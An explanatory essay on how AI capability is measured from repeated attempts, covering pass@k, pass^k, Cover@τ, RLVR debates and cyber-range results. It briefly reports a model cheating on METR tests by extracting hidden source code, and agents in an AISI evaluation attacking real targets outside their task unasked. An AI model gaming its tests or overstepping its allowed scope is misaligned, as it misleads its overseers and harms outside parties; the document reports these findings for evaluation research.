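# Measuring an AI system's capability by repeated attempts and counterfactual retries

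## What it means to say that an AI system can do something

Capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do, usually by giving it tasks and counting how often it succeeds. Developers and governments use the results when deciding whether to release a model, how to guard it and whom to warn. But a model given the same task several times often succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, so it can be hard to tell from a count of successes whether the model can do the task. This problem is most pressing when the task is dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network.

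### Three attempts in ten

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One test, "The Last Ones", was a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The network has around 20 machines on four subnets, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts without login credentials and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database.

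AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The conditions favoured the attacker because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off security alerts.

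On average, the failed attempts got more than halfway. If a finished attempt counts as all 32 steps, the three successes account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, which leaves about 18 for each of the seven failures.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version of the model saved at some point in its training) finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

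AISI judged the April model "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once someone has gained access to the network, and said that it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The May result does not settle what the April model could do, because it came from a different checkpoint. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model by its parameters (the numbers that training has fixed) and its architecture. By that convention, the April and May figures describe two different models with the same name. The shared name caused confusion when people debated whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's powers. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, traces part of the disagreement to people comparing GPT-5.5 with the earlier, weaker checkpoint.

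### Why the same model both succeeds and fails

Much of the variation comes from how language models produce text. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure converts these scores into probabilities and selects one token, usually at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes new scores from the text with that token added. Two attempts from the same prompt can therefore diverge at an early word, and one may go on to examine a mail server while the other examines a database. An evaluator can remove this source of chance by always taking the top-scoring token, but this shows only one of the many paths the model might have followed.

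On a long task, a small difference in how reliably a model completes each step can make a large difference in how often it finishes. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of the 32 steps succeeds with the same probability *q*, that the steps are independent, and that one failed step ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then *q*³². A model needs a *q* of about 96.3% to finish 30% of the time and about 98.4% to finish 60% of the time, so an increase of about two percentage points in *q* doubles the success rate.

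In a real attempt, a model can go back and repair a mistake, which this simplified chain ignores. The chain would give an average of about 18 completed steps, whereas AISI observed 22. Still, the arithmetic explains how a model can be very good at the parts of an attack but only occasionally complete all of it. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) reports the same pattern on another set of simulated networks, with high variance between runs and particular trouble with long chains of actions after the first break-in.

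The environment also adds variation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) classes The Last Ones as a "stateful" task, meaning that the effects of earlier actions persist. If the model crashes a service or locks an account in its first hour, the damage remains for the rest of the attempt.

Mythos Preview was still making progress, on average, as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. Some of the seven failures might have been successes with a higher token limit. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a failure may mean that the model ran out of tokens, and may give little evidence of whether it could have solved the task.

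### Attempt, context and success probability

Three terms make it easier to say what such a record measures.

An *attempt* is one complete run of a model on a task, from the first input to a scored outcome. Evaluators have to decide which runs count as complete and how to score them. In December 2026 AISI published results for Zero Energy, a much harder range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. An infrastructure fault cut one other GPT-6 Astra run short. AISI left that run out, which seems right, since the fault had nothing to do with the model. Scoring it as a failure would have changed GPT-6 Astra's result from 11 out of 11 to 11 out of 12.

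The way attempts are scored can greatly change an estimate of a model's capability. METR (2026), a non-profit, usually measures the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated in its tests, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. For the same runs, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR scored cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it scored them as successes, though the second figure is well outside the range METR considers reliable.

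*Context* is everything around the model in an attempt: the prompt, the tools, the sampling settings, the budget, any help from people and the state of the environment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models achieved their perfect scores in that context, and applying those scores to another context requires an argument.

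*Success probability*, or *p*, is the chance that one attempt at a given task in a given context succeeds. Its average over many tasks is pass@1, the usual headline score on a benchmark. The April model succeeded in three of ten attempts, so the best single estimate of its *p* is 0.3, but with so few attempts the true value could plausibly be much lower or higher.

More attempts would narrow that range, but they would not settle whether the model *can* finish The Last Ones. Even if AISI had run ten thousand attempts and established that *p* was exactly 0.3, two people could accept that number and still disagree about what "can" requires.

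### Capability, propensity and reliability

Distinguishing capability from propensity clears up some of the confusion. Propensity is how often a model does something unasked or by inclination. AISI explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access to do so. The ten attempts are therefore evidence about what the model can do when instructed, but they don't show whether it would attack a network of its own accord.

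Evidence of the other kind appeared later that year. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation, begun in July 2026, in which agents (models that act through tools over many steps) had access to the internet. In a small number of runs, the agents used it against real targets outside their task, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI counted 19 out-of-scope events, two involving its own GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving a model or models from another developer.

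A low rate means something different for capability than for propensity. If a model rarely attacks outsiders unasked, that may be because it rarely tries to, and it might succeed every time someone told it to. A propensity test can also yield evidence of capability by accident, since an agent that breaks into a real system unasked has shown that it can. Context affects both capability and propensity. METR thinks the cheating it observed reflects the wording of its prompts and task instructions as well as the model's inclinations.

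Reliability is harder to separate from capability, because some people think reliability is part of capability. McFadyen and colleagues measure the two separately. They count a task as within a model's "reach" if the model solves it in at least two independent attempts, a rule meant to exclude lucky one-off successes. They define "reliability" as the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within reach. By these definitions, The Last Ones would have been within the April model's reach, with a reliability of 30%, though McFadyen and colleagues leave the range out of this part of their analysis because it is only a single task. For Harding and Sharadin, by contrast, the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability at all. They add that for some harmful abilities, even one situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

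### General and specific abilities

Saying that a person can do something is ambiguous, and the same ambiguity arises with AI models. The statement may ascribe a general ability, such as a baseball player's ability to hit a home run, or a specific ability tied to an occasion, such as her ability to hit one on the next pitch. Harding and Sharadin use this example to explain that their subject is general ability. A player keeps that ability through a long run of strikeouts and even while she is asleep.

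The sentence "Mythos Preview can complete The Last Ones" is normally a general claim. Seven failures do not refute it, any more than seven strikeouts show that a batter cannot hit home runs. "Mythos Preview can complete The Last Ones on its next attempt, with 100 million tokens" is a specific claim, and with *p* near 0.3 it would be rash to rely on it. People who ask about capability may mean either kind. A regulator deciding whether a model needs safeguards is asking about the general kind, since the model will run on many occasions that nobody can list in advance. A security team that has just found the model at work inside its network needs to know whether it can succeed on this attempt.

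General claims also differ in scope. The Last Ones is one network, while the claim people care about concerns company networks in general, most of which have some defences. Harding and Sharadin point out that any test replaces an ability with particular tasks and a scoring rule, and that the results are evidence about the ability only to the extent that those tasks resemble the situations in which it will matter. This is why AISI limited its verdict to small and weakly defended systems, and even ten successes in ten attempts would not have justified a broader one.

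### Four answers, and why the choice matters

There are four main views on when a mixed record shows that a model can do a task. The most permissive is that one success is enough, so Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones from the moment it first did. A stricter view is that success must be reliable, and 3 in 10 would fall short of most thresholds. On the conditional analysis, which Harding and Sharadin defend, the model has the capability if it would reliably succeed were it to try. On the last view, the answer depends on who is making the attempts and what the consequences of each attempt are for them. A 30% chance may be plenty for a criminal who can try fifty times, but of little use to a spy whose first failure would expose the operation.

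The choice matters in practice because the same ten runs can support very different conclusions. One evaluator could cite the model's three complete takeovers of a corporate network, without human help, as proof of danger, while another could cite its 70% failure rate against a network that nobody was defending. Coverage in April was already divided. AISI called the model a step up in a field that was already moving fast, while Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* introduced the same result by saying the model was "less effective" at complex attacks.

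Testers also build the choice into their scoring rules, often without arguing for it. Epoch AI's survey of public cyber tests shows that OpenAI reports results on its own cyber ranges by pass@16, which credits a model with a range if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Such a rule would count the April record as a pass, though AISI's published average of 22 steps out of 32 suggests a model that usually gets stuck. A reader who compares the two developers' models on such figures is partly comparing scoring rules. Epoch AI had to collect scores under several different rules to build its index.

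The four answers differ less when a model succeeds in every run or in none. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, so the answers mostly agree about what each model could do on that network, in that context. Mixed results tend to appear earlier, while an ability is still emerging. In April 2026, the best model finished an undefended network three times in ten. Companies that read this as a 70% failure rate and put off strengthening their defences had about eight months before two models were finishing a hardened network every time, in December.

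## The view that one success in many attempts is enough

On this view, Mythos Preview's seven failures on The Last Ones do not count against it, because it also succeeded. One argument for the view is that a model that has written a working program can write one, even if it fails on other occasions. The other is that anyone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one can keep running the model until it produces a right one. The result is as good as the output of a model that never fails, though getting it takes more runs.

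Both arguments apply well to research mathematics. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two open problems in the run with a fixed budget, and reportedly five across all attempts. A correct proof is valuable however many failed ones came before it, and it would be odd to say that the model that produced it cannot prove the theorem. But the number of problems GPT-6 Astra "can" solve then depends on how many attempts it gets, which is a difficulty for this view.

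### From one attempt to many

The argument from use has a simple formula behind it. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *k* attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Even when *p* is very small, the chance of at least one success can become sizeable over many attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three example problems that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. With 100 attempts at each, Codex is almost certain to solve the first two at least once and has about a 39% chance of solving the third. The formula requires *p* to stay the same across attempts, which is reasonable when an evaluator sends the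 same prompt each time and resets everything in between.

In practice nobody knows *p*, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a record. They could run *k* attempts and note whether any succeeded, but the answer would vary a lot from one set of attempts to the next. Chen and colleagues instead drew *n* = 200 samples for each problem, counted the number *c* that were correct, and worked out what share of all possible sets of *k* samples would contain at least one correct one. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways of choosing *k* samples from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only failures. The estimate for one problem is

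1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For the April record of Mythos Preview, *n* is 10 and *c* is 3. Ten attempts contain 120 sets of three, and 35 of those consist entirely of failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 0.71. They contain 252 sets of five, of which 21 consist entirely of failures, so pass@5 is 0.92.

Setting *p* to 0.3 in the first formula is quicker, but it gives only 0.83 for pass@5. This is equivalent to drawing five of the ten attempts with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice and every draw has a 7 in 10 chance of being a failure. The estimator is based on drawing without replacement. Each failure drawn leaves fewer behind, so the chances of drawing another are 7/10, 6/9, 5/8, 4/7 and 3/6, which multiply to a 1/12 chance that all five are failures.

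The estimator is right on average. Any particular five attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁵, and the estimator averages over every set of five, so its expected value is exactly 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. The quick method is too low on average. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and an evaluator makes two attempts to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. The quick method gives 0 a quarter of the time, 0.75 half the time and 1 a quarter of the time, which averages 0.625. Chen and colleagues found that some of this shortfall remained even when *n* was more than five times *k*.

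The estimate is right on average but can be wrong in a given case. For pass@8, the April record gives an estimate of exactly 1, because only seven attempts failed and any eight of the recorded attempts must include a success. If *p* were 0.3, the true pass@8 would be 0.94.

The estimator also requires *n* to be the number of complete, independent attempts. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks for coding agents break this rule by counting each unit test (a small automatic check on a program) run on a single submission as an attempt. A submission that passes 4 of 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.98, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.00, although neither has solved its task. The paper's evidence is mostly synthetic, but the error is easy to see. The same error on The Last Ones would be to treat one attempt that completed 22 of 32 steps as 32 attempts with 22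 successes.

### Ten thousand samples, with and without a checker

Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. A version with further training solved 37.7% with one sample and 77.5% with 100. To get the 100-sample figures, someone has to run the unit tests on every sample and keep one that passes. When the researchers instead kept the sample with the highest average token probability, the further-trained version solved 44.5%.

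*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still the clearest demonstration of what repetition can do. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% coverage with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Coverage often grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each tenfold increase added a similar amount.

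Repetition could also be cheaper. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, five attempts with a DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. With 250 attempts, the DeepSeek model solved 56%, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. These results are good evidence for the argument from use.

Large-*k* scores can still distinguish between models, which is also some reassurance. None of the Pythia models, which had up to 12 billion parameters, solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 samples.

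The programming problems came with automatic tests. For the mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues used the answer key to measure coverage, then tried to pick out the right answers without it. They tried a majority vote, scoring by a second model, and a combination of the two. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but it raised the accuracy of the best selection method only from 40.5% to 41.4%. For more than half the problems, the samples included a right answer but the best method did not select it. A majority vote misses the right answer whenever a wrong one is more common.

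*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that more sampling makes up for a checker that rejects some right answers, but not for one that accepts some wrong ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer and one in every 100 wrong ones. About ten wrong answers will get through for each right one, whether the user draws a thousand samples or a million.

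The argument from use depends on who can recognise a success, while the argument from existence requires only that a right answer be among the attempts, whether or not anyone finds it. But the answer key can also be wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was marked wrong on all 10,000 attempts at one school mathematics problem, and Brown and colleagues discovered that the official answer was incorrect.

### Whether training adds abilities or only makes successes more frequent

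In 2025 the one-success standard became central to a dispute about how reasoning models get their abilities. Developers start from a base model, which has learned to predict text, and often then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model produces answers to problems with known solutions, a program marks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this teaches a model to solve new problems. They counted a problem as within a model's potential if any of *k* samples solved it, and raised *k* into the hundreds and beyond.

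The trained models did better when *k* was 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark in the main comparison as *k* rose to the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained counterpart at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes right answers more frequent but reduces the range of problems that a model can solve.

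Training can make a model better at *k* = 1 and worse at *k* = 100, even on a set of only two problems. Suppose a base model solves the first problem with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.02, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0. The average for a single attempt rises from 0.26 to 0.45, while the average pass@100 falls from 0.93 to 0.50.

One objection is that a large *k* rewards guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), which is unrelated to the paper of the same title by Jiang and colleagues, raises this objection for tasks with numerical answers and proposes Cover@τ, a measure with a reliability threshold. The objection is serious for AIME, a school mathematics competition that Yue and colleagues used. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in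 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this and read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems the models solved. On a set of easier school problems, the base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On AIME, it did so for 5 out of 6, excluding one unclear case. The researchers also found the same crossover on programming tasks, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test. I would not put much weight on six AIME problems, but guessing cannot easily explain the programming results.

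Other replies accept the large-*k* measure but dispute the conclusion. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) also sampled up to 1,024 times. Ordinary RLVR beat the starting model at every *k* on AIME and fell behind at large *k* only on MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark. A variant that trains on new versions of the problems stayed ahead on both. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of totals. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. A larger number stopped being solvable as training continued, so the gains did not show in the total.

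*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the losses. In a common form of RLVR, the model might produce eight answers to each question, and if all eight are wrong, the question has no effect on that round of training. If the model gets a question right twice in 256 attempts, there is a 94% chance that all eight answers will be wrong. The easier questions therefore have more influence on the training, which can make right answers to the hard ones even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which the model settles on a wrong approach during training before it finds the rare right one.

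Chance makes such losses hard to count. Kim and colleagues found that 17% of the test questions a base model had answered correctly one to four times in 256 attempts fell to zero correct answers after training. But if the model's true success rate on a question is 2 in 256, it has a 13% chance of failing all 256 new attempts even if the model hasn't changed.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that RLVR does create new capabilities, by making each step of a long task more reliable. If a model gets each of five steps right with probability 0.3, it completes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If the probability for each step rises to 0.7, the probability of completing all five rises to about 0.17. Wang and colleagues call the model capable of the task at the higher rate but not at the lower one.

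Much of the dispute is about how to describe that first model. It has a 92% chance of at least one success in 1,024 samples, and Yue and colleagues would then say that the base model could do the task all along. With the 128 samples that Wang and colleagues use, the chance is 27%, so the model would usually appear unable to do the task.

### Losses that pass@k can miss

Pass@k is also a poor measure of what a model has lost in training. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, note that it depends only on *p*, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. A model that can solve a problem in five ways gets the same score at every *k* as a model that can solve it in only one, if their values of *p* are equal.

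They trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model either with a form of RLVR or with further training on the model's own shortest correct answers. By three measures, answers became less varied under RLVR and more varied under the other method. Among correct solutions, the RLVR model's wording was about 15% less varied. Yet pass@8 and pass@32 showed no detectable difference between the two methods.

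On a set of harder problems, RLVR did not significantly change the original model's performance, while the other method lowered it by about 3 percentage points for *k* up to 4. Pass@k showed this loss only when the researchers included the original model in the comparison. Without it, RLVR's higher scores at *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 looked like a gain. This is a workshop paper on one small model, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger ones, but the point about *p* is algebraic and applies to any model.

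### A random text generator

The one-success view has a more serious problem if it doesn't limit the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues note that, with unlimited samples, any model that gives every possible text a non-zero probability will solve every problem. Their title alludes to the monkeys who eventually produce Shakespeare by typing at random forever.

Harding and Sharadin object to this view by imagining a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token in its vocabulary equally likely. UNIFORM has some chance of writing any reply that a capable language model would write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 20-token answer is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If any non-zero chance were enough, UNIFORM would be able to prove theorems and break into networks. But Harding and Sharadin conclude that it has very few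 abilities.

A defender might answer that the view requires an actual success, not just a chance of one. If UNIFORM has just printed a correct proof, the defender could argue, then it can do so. Harding and Sharadin reply that "can" has two senses here. It can mean that the circumstances allowed the proof to appear, or that UNIFORM has an ability to prove things. The second sense is the one that matters to an evaluator, and a freak result does not show that UNIFORM has that ability.

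A better defense of the view is that an actual success in a short record is good evidence that *p* is not tiny. If *p* were 0.001, ten attempts would produce a success only about 1% of the time. Nobody will ever see UNIFORM print a proof of more than trivial length, and anyone who did should suspect that the program was not random after all. One success is therefore still worth taking seriously, but only because it is evidence about *p*, and defenders of the view need to say how large *p* has to be.

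Counting a model as capable whenever its chance of success is above zero would not work, because a sampling setting can change whether that chance is zero. Yue and colleagues used a common sampling method that, at each step, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Any answer that needs a discarded token then has a probability of exactly zero, even though the same model could produce it with the setting off.

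### How small a probability is too small

Kim and colleagues set an explicit minimum, counting a question as within a model's range if *p* exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. In their experiments, they use 256 samples and count a question as out of range if none is correct, because 256 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time if *p* were 0.012.

Wang and colleagues use two thresholds for a model's success rate per attempt. They treat a task as beyond the model if the rate is below about 0.023, the equivalent bound for 128 failures in a row. They treat it as feasible if the rate is 0.125 or above, because eight attempts would then yield at least one success on average. They call the tasks in between transitional.

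| Minimum *p* | Where the number comes from | Attempts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | Range given by Kim and colleagues | About 3,000 to 300 |
| 0.012 | Kim and colleagues: no success in 256 samples | About 250 |
| 0.023 | Wang and colleagues: no success in 128 samples | About 130 |
| 0.125 | Wang and colleagues: one success expected in 8 | 23 |

These thresholds come from sampling budgets. Nothing distinctive happens in a model between success rates of 0.011 and 0.012, and a laboratory that drew twice as many samples would have arrived at a threshold about half as high. The limit is also loose under the rule based on 256 samples, because a question with a *p* of 0.001 still has a 23% chance of showing a success and counting as within range.

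A fixed threshold also applies the same standard to very different tasks. Someone who knows nothing about a subject and guesses at random on a test with four options per question has a *p* of 0.25, twice the highest figure in the table. A model that finds a 20-token answer once in 10,000 attempts falls below every figure in the table, although its success rate is 10⁹⁶ times that of UNIFORM. The problem with UNIFORM is that its output has nothing to do with the question, and a minimum for *p* does not test for that. Comparing *p* with the success rate of blind guessing is a better test of this, but it does not show whether the model's rate is high enough to be useful.

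The threshold also depends on what counts as one attempt. Suppose a model has a 0.01 probability of solving a task on each try and has access to a reliable checker. If an evaluator counts twenty tries as one attempt, *p* rises to 0.18 and the task moves from out of reach to feasible on Wang and colleagues' scale. Agents that test and revise their own work already do something similar. Attempts also differ greatly in size. Yue and colleagues capped each answer at 16,384 tokens, so 3,000 of their samples would use at most 49 million tokens, about half the allowance for one attempt at The Last Ones.

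The most defensible threshold is based on a particular person's budget. Someone who can afford *k* attempts, check the results and tolerate the failures has a good chance of success if *p* is somewhat above 1/*k*. This threshold depends on the person as well as the model, and would be lower for a government than for a hobbyist. The choice of threshold hardly matters for the April version of Mythos Preview, because its *p* of about 0.3 is above every figure in the table. It matters much more for a model that has failed ten times out of ten. A model with a *p* of 0.01 would fail all ten attempts 90% of the time, but an attacker who could afford 300 attempts with it would have a 95% chance of getting in.

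## The view that a capability requires reliable success

On the view that a capability requires reliable success, an AI model that finishes The Last Ones in three attempts out of ten cannot yet complete it. People apply the same standard in everyday speech when they deny an ability to someone who succeeded by luck. For example, few people would say that someone who guesses a safe's combination on the first try can open safes.

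Another argument for the view is that people often act on a model's first answer. A small-business owner who asks a model to work out her tax bill usually gets one answer and uses it. If the model gets such questions right one time in five, she will probably pay the wrong amount, even if a later attempt would have been correct. The case for counting a single success depends on the user being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, which she can't do.

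These arguments support different thresholds. The lucky safe-opener had a tiny chance of success, no better than blind guessing. Blind guessing would never get through a 32-step attack, so Mythos Preview's three successes were not luck in that sense. People also ordinarily say that someone can do something despite a low success rate, as when they say the baseball player can hit home runs. The tax example supports a high threshold for relying on the model. The owner could accept that the model can do the calculation and still refuse to use it without checking its work.

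### Pass^k and Cover@τ

*Pass^k* is the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass^k = *p*^*k*

Reliability can be measured as the chance that a model succeeds on every one of several attempts. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Yao and colleagues introduced this measure in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It suits customer service because a company needs its agent to handle every customer's refund correctly.

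Evaluators can estimate pass^k in the same way as pass@k, except that they count the sets of *k* attempts that all succeeded. With *c* successes in *n* attempts, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). Ten attempts contain 45 pairs. The April record of Mythos Preview has three successes, which form three pairs, so pass^2 is about 0.07. The May record has six successes, which form 15 pairs, so pass^2 is about 0.33. The success rate doubled between the two checkpoints, but the estimated chance of succeeding twice in a row rose fivefold.

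*Cover@τ* is the share of tasks on which a model's success probability is at least τ. An evaluator who thinks that a model can do a task only if it succeeds at least 80% of the time would report Cover@0.8. Plotting Cover@τ against τ from 0 to 1 gives a curve that never rises.

*Beyond Pass@k*, the 2025 paper that proposed Cover@τ, points out that counting a problem as solved when most of the model's answers are correct amounts to setting τ at 0.5. That point on the curve matters in practice because above it, a user with no answer key can make a model more reliable by taking a majority vote. If *p* is 0.7, the majority of 11 independent answers is right 92% of the time. If *p* is 0.4 and the wrong answers all agree with one another, the majority is right only 25% of the time. This works only for tasks with short answers that a user can compare, which rules out tasks such as attacking a network.

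### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks. Model A has a 0.1 chance of success on every task. Model B always succeeds on one task and always fails on the other nine. Both have an average success rate of 10%, so the usual headline score does not distinguish them.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 10% | 10% |
| pass@10 | 65% | 10% |
| pass^10 | Almost 0 | 10% |
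| Cover@0.05 | 100% | 10% |
| Cover@0.5 | 0% | 10% |

With ten attempts at each task, model A will solve six or seven of the ten tasks at least once, while model B will solve only one, over and over. Model A is more useful to someone who can check answers, and model B to someone who can't but knows which task it can do.

Real models differ in the same way, though less starkly. *Beyond Pass@k* compares models trained with several RLVR methods on new problems from OMEGA, a set of mathematics tasks. The models trained with GRPO and GSPO had almost the same average success rate, 17.9% and 18.0%. At a threshold of 0.2, the GRPO model covered more problems (22.7% against 20.3%), but at 0.8 the GSPO model covered more (15.4% against 12.0%). The base model covered 14.9% of problems at 0.2 and only 1.1% at 0.8. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that base models catch up when *k*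 is large, since a base model succeeds only rarely on most of the problems it can solve.

### Why a large *k* ignores reliability

Pass@k and Cover@τ are closely related. For a single task with success probability *p*, the formula for pass@k can be written as an integral:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* = ∫₀^*p* *k*(1 − τ)^(*k*−1) dτ

The integral runs over every threshold τ up to *p*, which are exactly the thresholds that the task meets. Averaging over all the tasks therefore replaces "does this task meet the threshold?" with "what share of tasks meets it?", and that share is Cover@τ:

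pass@k = ∫₀¹ *k*(1 − τ)^(*k*−1) Cover@τ dτ

So pass@k is a weighted average of the Cover@τ curve. The weights *k*(1 − τ)^(*k*−1) are the density of a Beta(1, *k*) distribution, a probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. When *k* is 1, every threshold has the same weight, and pass@1 is the area under the curve. When *k* is 10, thresholds below 0.1 receive 65% of the weight. When *k* is 100, thresholds below 0.05 receive more than 99% of it. As *k* grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which *p* is above zero, however small *p* is.

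The same steps applied to pass^k give weights of *k*τ^(*k*−1), which favour high thresholds instead. When *k* is 10, thresholds above 0.9 receive 65% of the weight. As *k* grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks on which the model never fails. A very large *k* is a poor choice for either measure, because a random text generator would count as capable of every task under pass@k, and a model that fails a task once in a million attempts would count as incapable of it under pass^k.

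If one model's Cover@τ curve is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is also at least as high for every *k*. The reverse is not true, since model A's pass@k is never below model B's, but model B's Cover@τ is higher at every threshold above 0.1. A published curve would let readers apply their own thresholds, whereas a single pass@k score already includes the tester's weighting of them.

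### Ceilings and floors in recent tests

Some recent benchmarks report pass@k and pass^k together, as a ceiling and a floor. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling two sets of accounts, with eight attempts at each. Experts wrote an average of about 14 criteria per task, and an attempt passed only if it met all of them.

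| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

A different model leads each column. The differences at the top are too small to mean much, since a pass^8 of 2.6% is about four tasks and 1.9% is three. The gap between ceiling and floor is much larger. The other five models in the test each solved some tasks at least once, but none solved any task in all eight attempts.

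The three columns also show where these models fall between model A and model B. If Claude Fable 5 had a 9.5% chance of success on every task, its pass@8 would be 55% and its pass^8 would be almost zero. Its actual pass@8 of 20.1% means its successes are concentrated on about a fifth of the tasks, where it succeeds on nearly half of its attempts. That rate is too high to be a fluke, but someone would still need to check the accounts before signing them off. In one failed attempt, Claude Fable 5 mistook a program director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted funds.

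These low scores do not show how well the models do bookkeeping in general, because Benchek and colleagues picked the companies whose tasks had been hardest for three earlier models. They did this partly so that the benchmark would separate the best models.

*New Paper*, a summary of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), reports that agents' accuracy rose substantially over 18 months while their reliability improved only modestly. The Princeton project behind it uses "reliability" broadly, to include coping with faulty tools and knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong. But its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* also finds a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model it covers.

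### Losing a capability or losing reliability

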